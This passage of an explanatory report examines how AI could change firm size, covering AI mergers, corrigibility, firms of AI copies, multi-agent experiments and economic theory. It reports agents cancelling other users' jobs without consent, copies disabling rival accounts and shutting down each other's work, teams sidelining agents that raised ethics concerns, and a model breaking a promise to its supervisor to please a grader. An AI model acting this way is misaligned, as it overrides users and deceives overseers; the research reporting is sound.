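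Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's constraints hold even if the AI is hostile. The parties still have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does. So far the system covers one agent under one contract, and it cannot add terms that the contract leaves out. If Hart's power plant and coal mine had used the system, it would have enforced every term they wrote, but it could not have supplied the missing term about ash.

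Other tools could reduce the remaining costs of trading. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests letting an AI certify to a trading partner that it has sufficient funds without revealing its balance. It also recommends keeping records of an agent's past conduct, but these fail if an agent with a bad record can return under a new identity. Arbitrators could settle disputes over large deals, though only at human speed.

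As contracts improve, AIs have less reason to merge. In the extreme case, Crémer's reverse puzzle, two AIs could bind themselves by contract to act exactly as if they had merged, so they would not need to merge. But some of the same technology would also lower the cost of merging. The parties to a proof-carrying contract can check remotely which software the Airlock is running, and two merging AIs might use the same method to check the new AI's program. In the earlier example, halving the cost of trading makes trading cheaper than merging unless *C* also falls below 30.

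### AIs that people can correct

The 2019 post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, by Dai, draws two implications for people if AIs can merge easily. One is a reply to Robin Hanson, who had compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property. Hanson hoped that robots would keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need laws among themselves, so trying to preserve those laws would probably be futile. This follows only if nearly all AIs merge into one bloc. Several blocs would still need rules for dealing with one another, although those rules might not protect people.

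The other implication concerns corrigible AIs, which let people shut them down or change how they work. Dai argued that a corrigible AI seemingly could not merge with another AI unless the other AI is corrigible in the same way. People would either lose control of the AI they started with or still be able to correct the merged AI, in which case they could remove the other AI's goals from it.

A corrigible AI might therefore have to keep trading while its rivals merged. In the earlier example, it would pay 3 a year, while its rivals would pay the equivalent of 2. Dai worried that this would make corrigible AIs less competitive, which would give developers a reason to build AIs that people cannot correct. Cheaper contracts would reduce the disadvantage, and would eliminate it if trading cost less than 2 a year.

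The AI researcher Matthew Barnett expects AIs' ability to coordinate to grow gradually. Current AIs cannot merge, and future ones will differ in how well they coordinate. He therefore expects power to concentrate gradually, giving people time to notice and respond before the harm becomes extreme. He also thinks people will hand over control to AIs when AIs coordinate only modestly better than humans. Until then, law and trade should survive, because even powerful agents usually lose less through them than through conflict.

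Gradual improvement could still lead to sudden mergers, because merging has a threshold. In the example with no agency cost, two AIs will stay separate if *C* is 61 and merge if it is 59. If many pairs of AIs have similar costs, a small improvement could lead many of them to merge at about the same time. If their costs differ widely, mergers will be spread over a longer period, as Barnett expects. The first AIs to merge would probably be those that have simple goals and similar beliefs and trade a lot with each other.

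## A firm staffed by copies of one AI

Before two AIs merge, they have to agree on how much each one's goals will count and then check a new program. Copies of a single AI can skip both steps. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that a firm could grow far larger than any human firm if it were staffed by copies of one artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. The copies would not need explicit utility functions if they all tried to do what one person, such as the firm's chief executive, wanted.

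### Workers who want the same thing

Large firms already have some advantages, such as spreading fixed costs over more sales. Dai adds that monopolies in different industries can gain by merging. Suppose a monopolist makes cloth for $10 a metre and sells it to a furniture maker for $30. The furniture maker won't pay $30 for another metre that would bring in only $20, so the two firms miss a joint gain of $10. If they merged, the furniture division could get the cloth at cost.

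If the monopolist instead offered that last metre for $15, the customer could get a discount by saying that cloth is worth little, and would say so about every metre. Dai argues more generally that people with different values often cannot learn the truth just by asking each other. This problem remains after a merger in a human firm, where the cloth division may inflate its reported cost. Copies that all wanted the same outcome would have no reason to mislead one another.

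Dai thinks human firms stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. A firm of copies would avoid almost all the costs that come from differing values, including monitoring, auditing and lost opportunities to trade. It would not need high-powered incentives, so it would not matter that an owner cannot credibly promise them. It also would not have to pay extra to get both honest reports and hard work, as Friebel and Raith's merged firm does.

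Considering only efficiency, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AI should not run the whole economy. A country that put all its productive resources under one AI might then outcompete countries that refused to.

Nick Bostrom had made part of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that a reader quoted under Dai's post. Bostrom noted that the modules of an AI system, unlike human workers, need not have preferences of their own. A system made of such "perfectly loyal parts" would avoid many agency costs. It would also keep secrets more easily, because it would have no unhappy employees for a rival to bribe.

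Carl Shulman had considered a similar prospect for whole brain emulations, which are hypothetical computer copies of particular people's minds. Dai thinks groups of emulations could not grow as large as groups of AI copies. A firm that gives each job to the emulation best at it will employ copies of many people with different values, and a firm that avoids this by copying only one person will give many jobs to someone less suited to them. Dai expects that an AI could specialise and probably keep its values, but training it for a speciality changes it, so its owner would have to check that only its skills had changed.

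### Costs that have nothing to do with values

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepted much of this but thought it left out another kind of problem. Shah had worked in large companies and had not felt at odds with their aims, but found that a company's plan, so far as it had one, was too large and complex to understand easily. Even workers who shared all of the company's values would need somebody to explain it to them.

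Dai replied that costs of this kind cannot limit the size of a firm whose managers are all aligned with it. Such a firm could adopt Hanson's "divisions" arrangement and run each unit much like a separate company, so most of the plan would never need explaining. This is the selective intervention puzzle again, but the usual answers don't apply because copies that wanted only what the owner wanted would not care who kept the revenue.

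Shah then pointed out that everybody can see which firms succeed when separate firms compete, but that this information would be lost if they were divisions of one firm, which survive or fail together. Shah guessed that this loss was small. Dai answered that the firm could keep separate accounts for each division and close those that lost money, though it might struggle to judge how much a division helped the others. Shah had been imagining that each division would be the only supplier of its kind, so the firm would have to keep even an inefficient one, but was not sure this would happen.

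Shah's worry may deserve more weight than Shah gave it. Suppose the upholstery division truthfully reports that a chair cover costs $20. If no other workshop exists, nobody may ever discover a method that would cut the cost to $15. Even honest accounts don't show what a rival would have spent. The firm could make several divisions compete, but if copies of one AI ran them all, they might all overlook the same method.

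By the end of the exchange, Shah was more convinced that agency problems outweigh the other costs. Dai remained somewhat uncertain because Hanson had once said that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". Dai asked which other factors Hanson had in mind but got no answer.

### Google as a single mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described such a firm in more detail in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He imagines copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replacing the company's 30,000 middle managers. A central AI, "mega-Sundar", sends out specialised copies of itself and absorbs what they learn. The copies share internal representations instead of sentences, so they rarely misunderstand one another. The firm can also copy a whole team that has worked well and assign the copies to a thousand other projects. Following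 the writer Gwern Branwen, Patel suggests that excellent companies fail to take over every market today because they consist of people, who cannot be copied.

A firm like this would avoid many of the costs that Shah and Dai describe. Patel still does not think a single giant firm is inevitable. Planning inside a firm needs an outside measure of success, which market profits and losses now provide, and a firm that grows too large may drift away from what its customers want. Shah has a similar worry about the loss of rivals.

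Patel also expects one agency problem to get worse. The AI managers would know everything about the business, while the shareholders would know as little as they do now. Jensen and Meckling's agency costs would therefore grow between managers and owners, even though they would disappear between managers and staff. Patel gave the whole picture a 25 per cent chance of being roughly right.

### One goal, separate contexts

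Dai and Patel both assume that copies with the same aims will act much like a single mind. Researchers can partly test this on today's AI agents, language models that use tools and work through long tasks on their own. Agents running on the same model share its parameters, the numbers set during training, but each agent has its own context, the instructions, messages and files it has read so far.

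Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of Dai's case in *Aligning AI Teams*. They gave the same programming job either to one agent or to a team of one project manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model and worked towards the same goals. The job was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000.

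No software could both catch 95 per cent of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 per cent of them meant treating at least 27 people. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the average would exceed $1,000 even if no one else was treated. The agents therefore had to compromise, and the experiment compared the compromises that teams and single agents chose.

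The teams let many more patients go untreated. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. The models ranked differently on a second job, recommending news articles when the most popular ones were mostly false. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

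To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI read the agents' transcripts. Single agents were more likely to test the finished software, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it, while agents in teams tended to stay within their own part of the program. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap in the sepsis job, but much less of the gap in the news job. Letting the agents chat as a group or review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for safety, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

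No agent in these teams stood to gain from a missed patient. The harm arose because the manager's instructions, like an incomplete contract, made no one responsible for the finished product. In Grossman and Hart's terms, nobody held the residual rights of control until the safety lead received them. So authority can be useful even among workers with no conflict of interest. It is also easy to provide here, since any copy can hold it and nobody has to buy anything. The size of the gaps may not be typical, because Srinivasan and colleagues chose jobs in which earlier work had found a gap, and they tested only Claude models.

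*When Agents Coordinate* (2026) gives a purer example of Hanson's point. Eight coding agents each had to write one step of a calculation. All ten attempts failed over whether to round the figures at every step or only at the end. Either convention would have worked if every agent had used it. The agents discussed rounding in every attempt but never settled it, because the choice concerned how their steps fit together and was not part of any agent's task.

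Agents can also fail to pool what they know. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four agents on the same model chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while the facts that only one of them knew favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents were right about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of the other models only 17 to 36 per cent. These shortfalls are an example of Shah's cost of communication, which was large here for every model except Claude Mythos 5.

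### Whether better models solve the problem

In 2025 Mert Cemri and colleagues examined 1,642 records of agent teams at work and sorted their failures into 14 types. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) groups these into poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the result. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough, because "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" if their structure is flawed (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026).

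Newer results only partly support this. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on twelve tasks in which business success conflicted with ethics. Teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 did better on business and worse on ethics. In the ten consulting tasks, some agents raised ethical concerns, and their teammates stopped emailing them. The table shows how far the teams' ethics scores fell below the single agents' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, and what changed with a newer model.

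| Task | Shortfall with Opus 4.1 | Shortfall with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting proposals | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis software | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Using a better model evidently does not guarantee a better team. The newer model nearly removed the shortfall in two kinds of task but left it unchanged in the third. Shen and colleagues found no general shortfall in the OpenAI models they tested, although one scored poorly on ethics even when working alone. The sepsis result did not mark a trend, since Srinivasan and colleagues later found their largest gap in the same task with a much more capable model.

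Teams do better when a job divides into parts that barely depend on each other. Anthropic set 45 agents who shared a discussion forum to look for security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents working separately. The team used about four times as much computation and searched more of the code. Where both had searched, they used a similar amount of computation per flaw. But only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. In *CooperBench* (Khatua and Zhu, 2026), by contrast, two agents each added a feature to the same program, and the features could conflict. The pairs succeeded 30 per cent less often on average than one agent that added both features.

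These experiments show that shared parameters and a shared goal are not enough to make copies act as a single agent. They are weaker evidence about Patel's firm, whose copies would pool their memories, because the agents in these studies could only exchange messages and files. If future copies can easily absorb each other's experience, failures caused by separate contexts should become rarer.

### Same model, different instructions

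Copies of one AI may also receive different goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied groups of users who had to share something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. Either a single agent served every user, or each user had a separate agent, with all the agents running on the same model and able to message each other. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5. The first two rows show the value the agents achieved as a share of the best possible, and the last shows how often both an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who lost that slot got a new one.

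| Shared resource | One agent for all users | One agent per user | One agent per user, after the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | Better than one agent for all, in groups of 4 or 8 |
| Time before a software release | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |

Larger groups did worse with the computing budget, partly because many agents never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent as groups grew from four users to sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent roughly four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

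The remedies were ordinary management. For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with no jobs of its own and told it to put the most valuable work first. For the software release, they told the agents which changes mattered most and dropped the least important one. In the clinic, they told every agent to book an urgent patient that day instead of offering an alternative. They gave these instructions only to the teams, so the last column shows that the gap can close, but not that a team works better than a single agent.

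Another of their experiments found that much of the apparent conflict between users came from agents not reading their messages. Agents ordered food or booked a trip for a group in which one user had a special request. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did. In almost every team run, somebody sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent read it before ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent of runs. The researchers then repeated the failed runs, but blocked the agent from ordering until it had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73 per cent of these runs honoured the request, compared with 46 per cent when the researchers repeated the failed runs without the block.

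In an Anthropic experiment, copies of the same Claude model came into open conflict. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The agents took one another for saboteurs, and they disabled rival accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' work. With two older models, in most runs either one agent won by force or the conflict did not end. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the 120 runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out.

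An owner who told each copy to run its division exactly as an independent firm would, and to maximise that division's profit, would bring back the rivalry that copying was supposed to remove. The arrangement in Dai's reply to Shah needs copies that behave like rivals only as far as this helps the whole firm, so each copy must have some idea of what the whole firm needs.

### Copies that all make the same choice

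Identical workers also tend to make the same choices, a problem that human firms rarely face. When Anthropic started 30 agents on a shared programming project at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. Too many of them may also choose the same task and leave another undone.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, measured what this can cost. Nine agents each had one job to send to either of two servers before a deadline. Server A could process six jobs and server B two, so if *m* agents chose A and *b* chose B, the number of completed jobs was

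min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2).

The agents in each group of nine had reason to think that A was out of order until the researchers showed them all a record of a job that had just succeeded there. In all 24 groups of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents that knew A would stay up once it recovered, all nine then chose A. They completed six jobs and left B idle, whereas seven agents at A and two at B would have completed eight.

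All nine agents chose A because they had the same instructions and evidence, not because they were selfish. With the other eight at A, any one agent had a two-in-three chance of success there and was certain to succeed at B, so switching to B would have been better for both that agent and the group. Choosing at random would also have been better. If each agent had picked B with a probability of one in four, they would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average.

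A small difference between agents can lead them to make different choices. Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a number without saying what it was for. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, groups whose members had different numbers spread out over the servers and completed more jobs than groups whose members shared one number. A firm could easily number its copies, or have one of them assign the work. Shah's objection describes a harder case, in which nobody knows there is a second option and every copy fails to think of it.

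### Copies that work for the score

The savings Dai describes all depend on the copies wanting what the owner wants. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's work and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model trained this way might learn to serve its developers or to get high scores, and its behavior would look the same in either case as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

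Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training, and trained each version further on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

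| Version of the model | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly did what it thought the grader wanted, even when this went against the company's leadership. Its beliefs about scoring affected its behavior far more than stated preferences did in Zhou and Ackerman's tests. An AI like this would act as the multitask model predicts a person on a strong bonus would, neglecting or faking whatever the score doesn't measure.

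Copies of one AI could still conflict, even with identical parameters. If each copy wants a high score for its own work, their goals differ, like those of two runners who each want to win. The head of a division would still have a reason to exaggerate to head office, even if head office was another copy. If the firm rewarded only joint results, the copies would agree with each other, but they might agree to make the results look good.

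Højmark and colleagues studied one training run of an older model, mostly on short programming tasks, and their extra training may have changed more than the model's beliefs. The versions they studied also lacked the safety training that released models receive. But if an owner staffed a firm with copies of an AI that had this fault, every employee would have it, including the auditor. The auditor could not count on tips from employees, as an auditor in Williamson's merged firm can, and might have the same reason as the other employees to look away.

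## Whether AI makes firms larger or smaller

Most of the limits on firms described so far come from motives, but scattered knowledge would limit firms even if everybody in them were honest and wanted the same thing. AI may weaken this limit and so make firms larger. But it may also make dealing with outsiders so cheap that firms shrink.

### Knowledge on the spot

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) gives the classic account of scattered knowledge, as part of an argument against central planning. Hayek accepted that a board of well-chosen experts might collect the best scientific knowledge. But much of the knowledge people need at work concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". Someone in a factory knows that a machine is standing idle this week, and a shipper makes a living from knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. Such facts may be out of date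 before anyone can report them. They also disappear in statistics, which lump together goods that differ in place or quality, even when the difference should determine the decision. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave these decisions to the "man on the spot".

If a giant firm lets its division managers decide, they still have to fit their plans to everyone else's while knowing little about the rest of the economy. Hayek argued that prices let people do this. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises and thousands of users economise on it without needing to know which of the two happened.

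Hayek also observed that even a large factory keeps running because it can buy whatever it unexpectedly needs, such as roof tiles or stationery, on the market. A firm that owned everything could not do this because there would be no outside sellers.

### The prices a firm loses

Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that a planner who owns all the machines and materials cannot work out how to use them well. Because nobody trades them, they have no prices, and without prices the planner cannot tell which way of making something wastes the least. Peter Klein (1996), in *Economic Calculation and the Limits of Organization*, separates this argument from Hayek's, which is that the planner lacks information about what people want and what is available.

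Suppose a furniture maker can sew a chair cover in two hours on an old machine or one hour on a new one. If other firms rent out old machines for $5 an hour and new ones for $12, the old machine is cheaper, at $10 per cover instead of $12. If new machines rent for only $8 an hour, the new one is cheaper. A firm that owned every sewing machine would have no market rental prices to compare.

The economist Murray Rothbard applied this reasoning to firms. A firm that makes something for itself can check whether it is doing so cheaply as long as other firms still buy and sell the same thing. If it absorbs the whole market, it can no longer check. Rothbard, as quoted in *rothbard on size of firms* (2010), concluded that the best size for a firm "will always stop well short not only of One Big Firm" but also of closing any particular market.

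Klein prefers this explanation of firms' limits to Williamson's. It gives good reason to doubt that one firm could run the whole economy, but it explains little about ordinary firms, most of which stop growing long before they reach the limit it implies. A furniture maker could grow a hundredfold and still have market prices for sewing machines to go by, as long as outsiders kept trading them.

*The Visible Hand, The Invisible Hand and Efficiency* (Goldman and Gorton, 2000) describes how prices are lost from the first merger onward. In its model, two owners each employ an agent. One agent makes an input and sells it to the other, and the owners can base pay on the agreed price because it can reveal something about how hard the agents worked. An owner who employs both agents can coordinate their pay but loses this price. An internal price does not replace it. Agents in separate firms must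 agree on a price before goods change hands, and neither gets paid without a sale. Inside one firm, the goods move whether or not the divisions agree, so the agents have no reason to report an informative figure.

The missing information in this model is about effort. A firm staffed by copies of an AI that always worked as hard as the owner wanted would not need that information, but it would still need to know what an hour on a sewing machine is worth elsewhere.

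Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, thought that planners could find such values by trial and error. A planning board would announce prices, tell factories to respond to them as firms in a market would, and raise the price of whatever ran short. In 1965 Lange added that a computer could now solve all the equations "in less than a second", a claim Klein doubts. Besides speed, the computer would need the facts that Hayek thought nobody could collect. But *Economic Calculation and the Organization of Markets* argues that a world without transaction costs would have no calculation problem. If so, the limit comes from transaction costs, which AI could lower.

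### What head office can process

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what happens to Hayek's argument when AI can record local knowledge and process far more of it than any manager could. They use property rights theory, in which owning an asset gives people more reason to invest in using it well. Their model has a head office and several local managers, as in a chain of cafés, where each manager can invest in learning what the neighbourhood likes.

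If nobody can transfer that knowledge, the managers should own the cafés. In the model, a café is worthless without its manager's knowledge, so head office would gain nothing by owning it, while the manager would lose the chance to earn a living from it independently. This argument from incentives leads to the same conclusion as Hayek's.

AI can make local knowledge transferable. It can digitise old records, learn an expert's habits from data on their past work, and find patterns that no person would notice. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customers regularly bought peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's analysts in Arkansas can now learn this from checkout data.

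Once the knowledge can move, two numbers matter. The coordination multiplier, λ, measures how much more a manager's learning is worth when head office directs that café together with others. Local autonomy, α, is the share of that learning's value that the manager could realise without head office. Suppose learning local tastes adds $100 a week to a single café working with head office. With a λ of 1.5 and an α of 0.2, the same learning would add $150 a week when head office coordinates several cafés and $20 when the manager works alone.

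The parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each party what it would add by joining the others, averaged over every order in which they could join. With two cafés, a manager joins before head office in half of the orders. In those orders, only a manager who owns the café can earn anything from it. In one order out of six, the manager joins after head office and before the other manager. The manager's learning is then worth λ times as much if head office owns both cafés. Central ownership therefore adds (λ − 1)/6 to the manager's reward for learning and removes α/2. It strengthens the incentive to learn if λ is greater than 1 + 3α, or 1.6 when α is 0.2.

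Head office also has to cope with all the information. If there are *N* cafés and it can process only *K* of them, central ownership is better when

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

The table gives the value that λ must exceed for ten cafés when α is 0.2. The last column shows a variation, devised for this report, in which head office lets the cafés it cannot process keep working with it as before.

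| Cafés that head office can process (*K*) | Threshold for λ in the model | Threshold if head office leaves the rest alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.22 | 2.22 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 1.49 |
| 8 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

If AI lets head office process all ten cafés instead of five, the threshold halves. The threshold is high when *K* is small because, in the model, managers get no reward for working with a head office that owns their café but cannot process it. In the variation, they keep that reward and lose only the ability to earn independently. AI that raises *K* therefore makes the most difference in firms whose head office cannot avoid interfering in businesses it does not understand.

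The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It is based only on the managers' incentives, but central ownership can also give head office more reason to invest. If head office's work matters most, central ownership may be better even below the threshold.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that λ is the same however many assets head office coordinates and whichever they are, an assumption they describe as quite strong. A café gains from sharing a supplier with another café, but it gains nothing from having the same owner as a shipping line. For unrelated businesses λ is 1 and the condition fails for any α above zero, so even unlimited processing power at head office would not by itself be a reason for one firm to own the whole economy.

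### Evidence from shops

Retailers began moving decisions to head office well before modern AI. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used its own computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Its co-founder said a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central staff decided what each shop would stock.

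Large retailers have grown at the expense of small ones. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 per cent of sales in the 1970s and now have over 40 per cent. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Across the private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s, and firms that spend heavily on information technology have grown more than others.

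Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find this broadly consistent with their model, though they warn that past trends may not predict the effects of much more powerful AI. A firm can also gain market share without widening its boundary. The firms that spent heavily on technology grew mainly in sales rather than staff, so some may have bought more of their work from other companies. Walmart's technology gave head office more control over its own shops, but it also made it easier to deal with outside companies. It sent suppliers live sales data and generated orders for them automatically, and those suppliers remained separate companies.

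### Why some decisions would stay local

Even an economy run entirely by AI would make some decisions locally, because signals take time to travel. Trading firms put their computers close to the exchange because milliseconds matter, and a rover on Mars has to steer itself. But local decisions don't require separate ownership, since one owner can run both the rover and the control room.

Incomplete contracts are a better reason for separate owners. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect contracts between machines to remain incomplete, because no model can predict everything and the machines themselves create new situations. An AI agent may then need the right that owners have in Grossman and Hart's theory, which is to decide what happens to an asset when the agent's instructions don't cover the situation.

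AI that can carry a manager's experience to head office can also carry head office's expertise to the manager, who may then need head office less. In the model, a rise in α has this effect. With all ten cafés processed, raising α from 0.2 to 0.5 lifts the threshold from 1.24 to 1.61. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect central control to prevail where businesses depend heavily on one another. They allow that people may keep an advantage in rare cases with little data, and that local decisions may work better in turbulent times, including the transition to powerful AI.

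### Scale, scope and a sudden jump

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) take up Coase's question of why one big firm doesn't carry out all production. They suggest that human firms stop growing mostly because people can share only so much information and most would rather not work. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers might train them not to shirk, although Hadfield and Koh warn that nobody can be sure what goals a trained agent is pursuing.

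AI may favour large producers because AI agents generate data as they work. A firm can use the data to improve one agent and then copy the improvement to all the others. People pass on experience too, but much more slowly. If costs keep falling as output grows, the largest producer has an advantage.

AI may also favour broad firms. An agent that has learned one trade may learn the next more easily, and cheaper coordination lets a firm keep more kinds of skill together. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2023 model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can merge to combine their capabilities or split to divide them. In the model, as AI lowers the cost of keeping different capabilities in one organisation and different markets come to need similar capabilities, the economy shifts abruptly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate in a wide range of industries.

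A simpler invented example shows how such a jump can happen. Suppose each pair of capabilities in a firm adds 10 a year in value because the two help each other, but costs 11 a year to coordinate. No firm should hold more than one capability. If the cost falls to 9, each pair yields a profit of 1. A firm with two capabilities has one pair and a firm with twenty has 190, so each capability it adds is worth more than the last. The small fall in cost raises the most profitable number of capabilities from one to as many as the firm can get.

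The example assumes every pair fits together equally well. If some pairs gain much less than others, firms will broaden gradually. Hadfield and Koh add that large firms do not necessarily have market power. If three firms each sold furniture, cloth and shipping, customers would still have three choices in every market. The firms would also stay below Mises's ceiling as long as they kept trading with one another.

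### Cheaper markets

The same tools could make firms smaller. AI agents can look for suppliers, compare offers and negotiate terms at very little cost, which would weaken Coase's reason for having firms. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a 2025 working paper by Peyman Shahidi and four co-authors, is named after this prospect.

In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) work out how it might happen. (This is Tassilo Klein, not Peter Klein.) When different suppliers' software has to work together, each pair may need its own connection. Ten suppliers then need up to 45 connections and a hundred need up to 4,950, so the cost of integration grows roughly with the square of the number of suppliers. If each supplier instead connects once to a shared standard, such as the Model Context Protocol for linking AI models to tools, a hundred suppliers need only a hundred connections, and the cost grows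 in proportion to the number of suppliers.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use almost the same arithmetic to support the opposite conclusion. They point out that a head office linked to each of its managers replaces the links that the managers would otherwise need with one another. In both cases, a hub reduces the number of links, and that hub can be either an owner or a standard that separate firms share.

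A standard makes suppliers easier to connect, but someone still has to check their work. In Klein and Wieczorek's model, part of the cost of checking grows slowly with the number of suppliers on a task, because a buyer can reuse the same tests. Another part grows with the square of that number, because the suppliers' work has to agree. Suppose checking *k* suppliers' work costs √*k* + *qk*², where *q* is the share of suppliers whose work has to agree.

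| Share whose work has to agree (*q*) | Cost of checking 4 suppliers | Cost of checking 9 suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 43.5 |

The eight coding agents that never agreed how to round their figures had a problem of this second kind. Klein and Wieczorek therefore expect outside suppliers to do well in research and drafting, where a buyer can review the work and reject it, but badly in bank ledgers and safety-critical control systems, where everything has to match.

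Klein and Wieczorek accept that AI also cuts costs inside firms. In Williamson's 1967 argument, each layer of management loses some information, so if five layers each preserve 90 per cent, only 59 per cent gets through all five. If AI raises each layer's rate to 98 per cent, 90 per cent gets through, and a larger hierarchy becomes workable. Klein and Wieczorek think this effect will dominate where knowledge is stable, as in logistics and manufacturing, so firms there will grow. They expect firms to break up in law, medicine and software, where knowledge changes quickly. An outside specialist can spread the cost of keeping up to date over hundreds of clients, and clients can quickly replace a specialist who falls behind.

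This reasoning is more convincing against a medium-sized firm than against a giant one. A firm with a hundred divisions could keep one legal research unit and spread its cost over all of them. But it would have no rival unit to switch to, the loss that Rohin Shah worried about in a firm of AI copies.

Klein and Wieczorek acknowledge that nobody has tested their prediction against data on firm sizes over time, and that they chose their equations for convenience. They founded a company that builds software for this kind of business. They say their prediction could be tested in a mature market built on a shared standard, where adding one more supplier should cost about the same however many there already are. So far they have only anecdotes, such as developers quickly connecting new tools through the Model Context Protocol.

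They expect a few huge companies to run the hubs, many tiny specialists to do the work, and firms that try to do both to struggle. A hub that controlled prices or decided which suppliers customers saw would stop being a neutral standard. Open technical rules may not prevent this. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Going Headless?*, point out that whoever runs the customer's AI agent still chooses which suppliers the agent uses, and can build a substitute for a successful one. Thousands of independent firms might then depend on a single large one, much as the owner of a desert oil well depends on the pipeline.

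### Which cost falls faster

A firm's boundary depends on the difference between two costs, so both sides can be right about what AI does and still be wrong about whether firms will grow or shrink. In the earlier example, the furniture maker brought four of its seven services in-house. AI could change its costs in several ways.

| Effect of AI | Market cost per service | Cost of organising the first inside | Extra cost of each further one | Services inside |
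|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $40 | $15 | 4 |
| Halves every cost | $50 | $20 | $7.50 | 4 |
| Halves market costs, cuts internal costs by a quarter | $50 | $30 | $11.25 | 2 |
| Cuts market costs by a quarter, halves internal costs | $75 | $20 | $7.50 | 7 |
| Halves market costs, stops internal costs from rising | $50 | $40 | $0 | 7 |

If AI halves every cost, the firm saves a lot of money but its boundary does not move. In the last row, which matters most for the giant firm, AI halves the cost of using the market and does not reduce the cost of organising the first service. The firm still takes in all seven services, because each new one is no harder to organise than the one before. A head office that could process any number of businesses would be in roughly this position.

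AI will probably lower both the cost of dealing with outside suppliers and the cost of managing work inside the firm. An agent that can check a supplier's invoices can also check a division's accounts. A standard that connects the furniture maker to an outside workshop would connect it to its own workshop just as cheaply. Which cost falls more may differ between activities, so the same firm could hand its bookkeeping to an outside agent and buy its upholsterer in the same year.

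### Someone has to answer for the work

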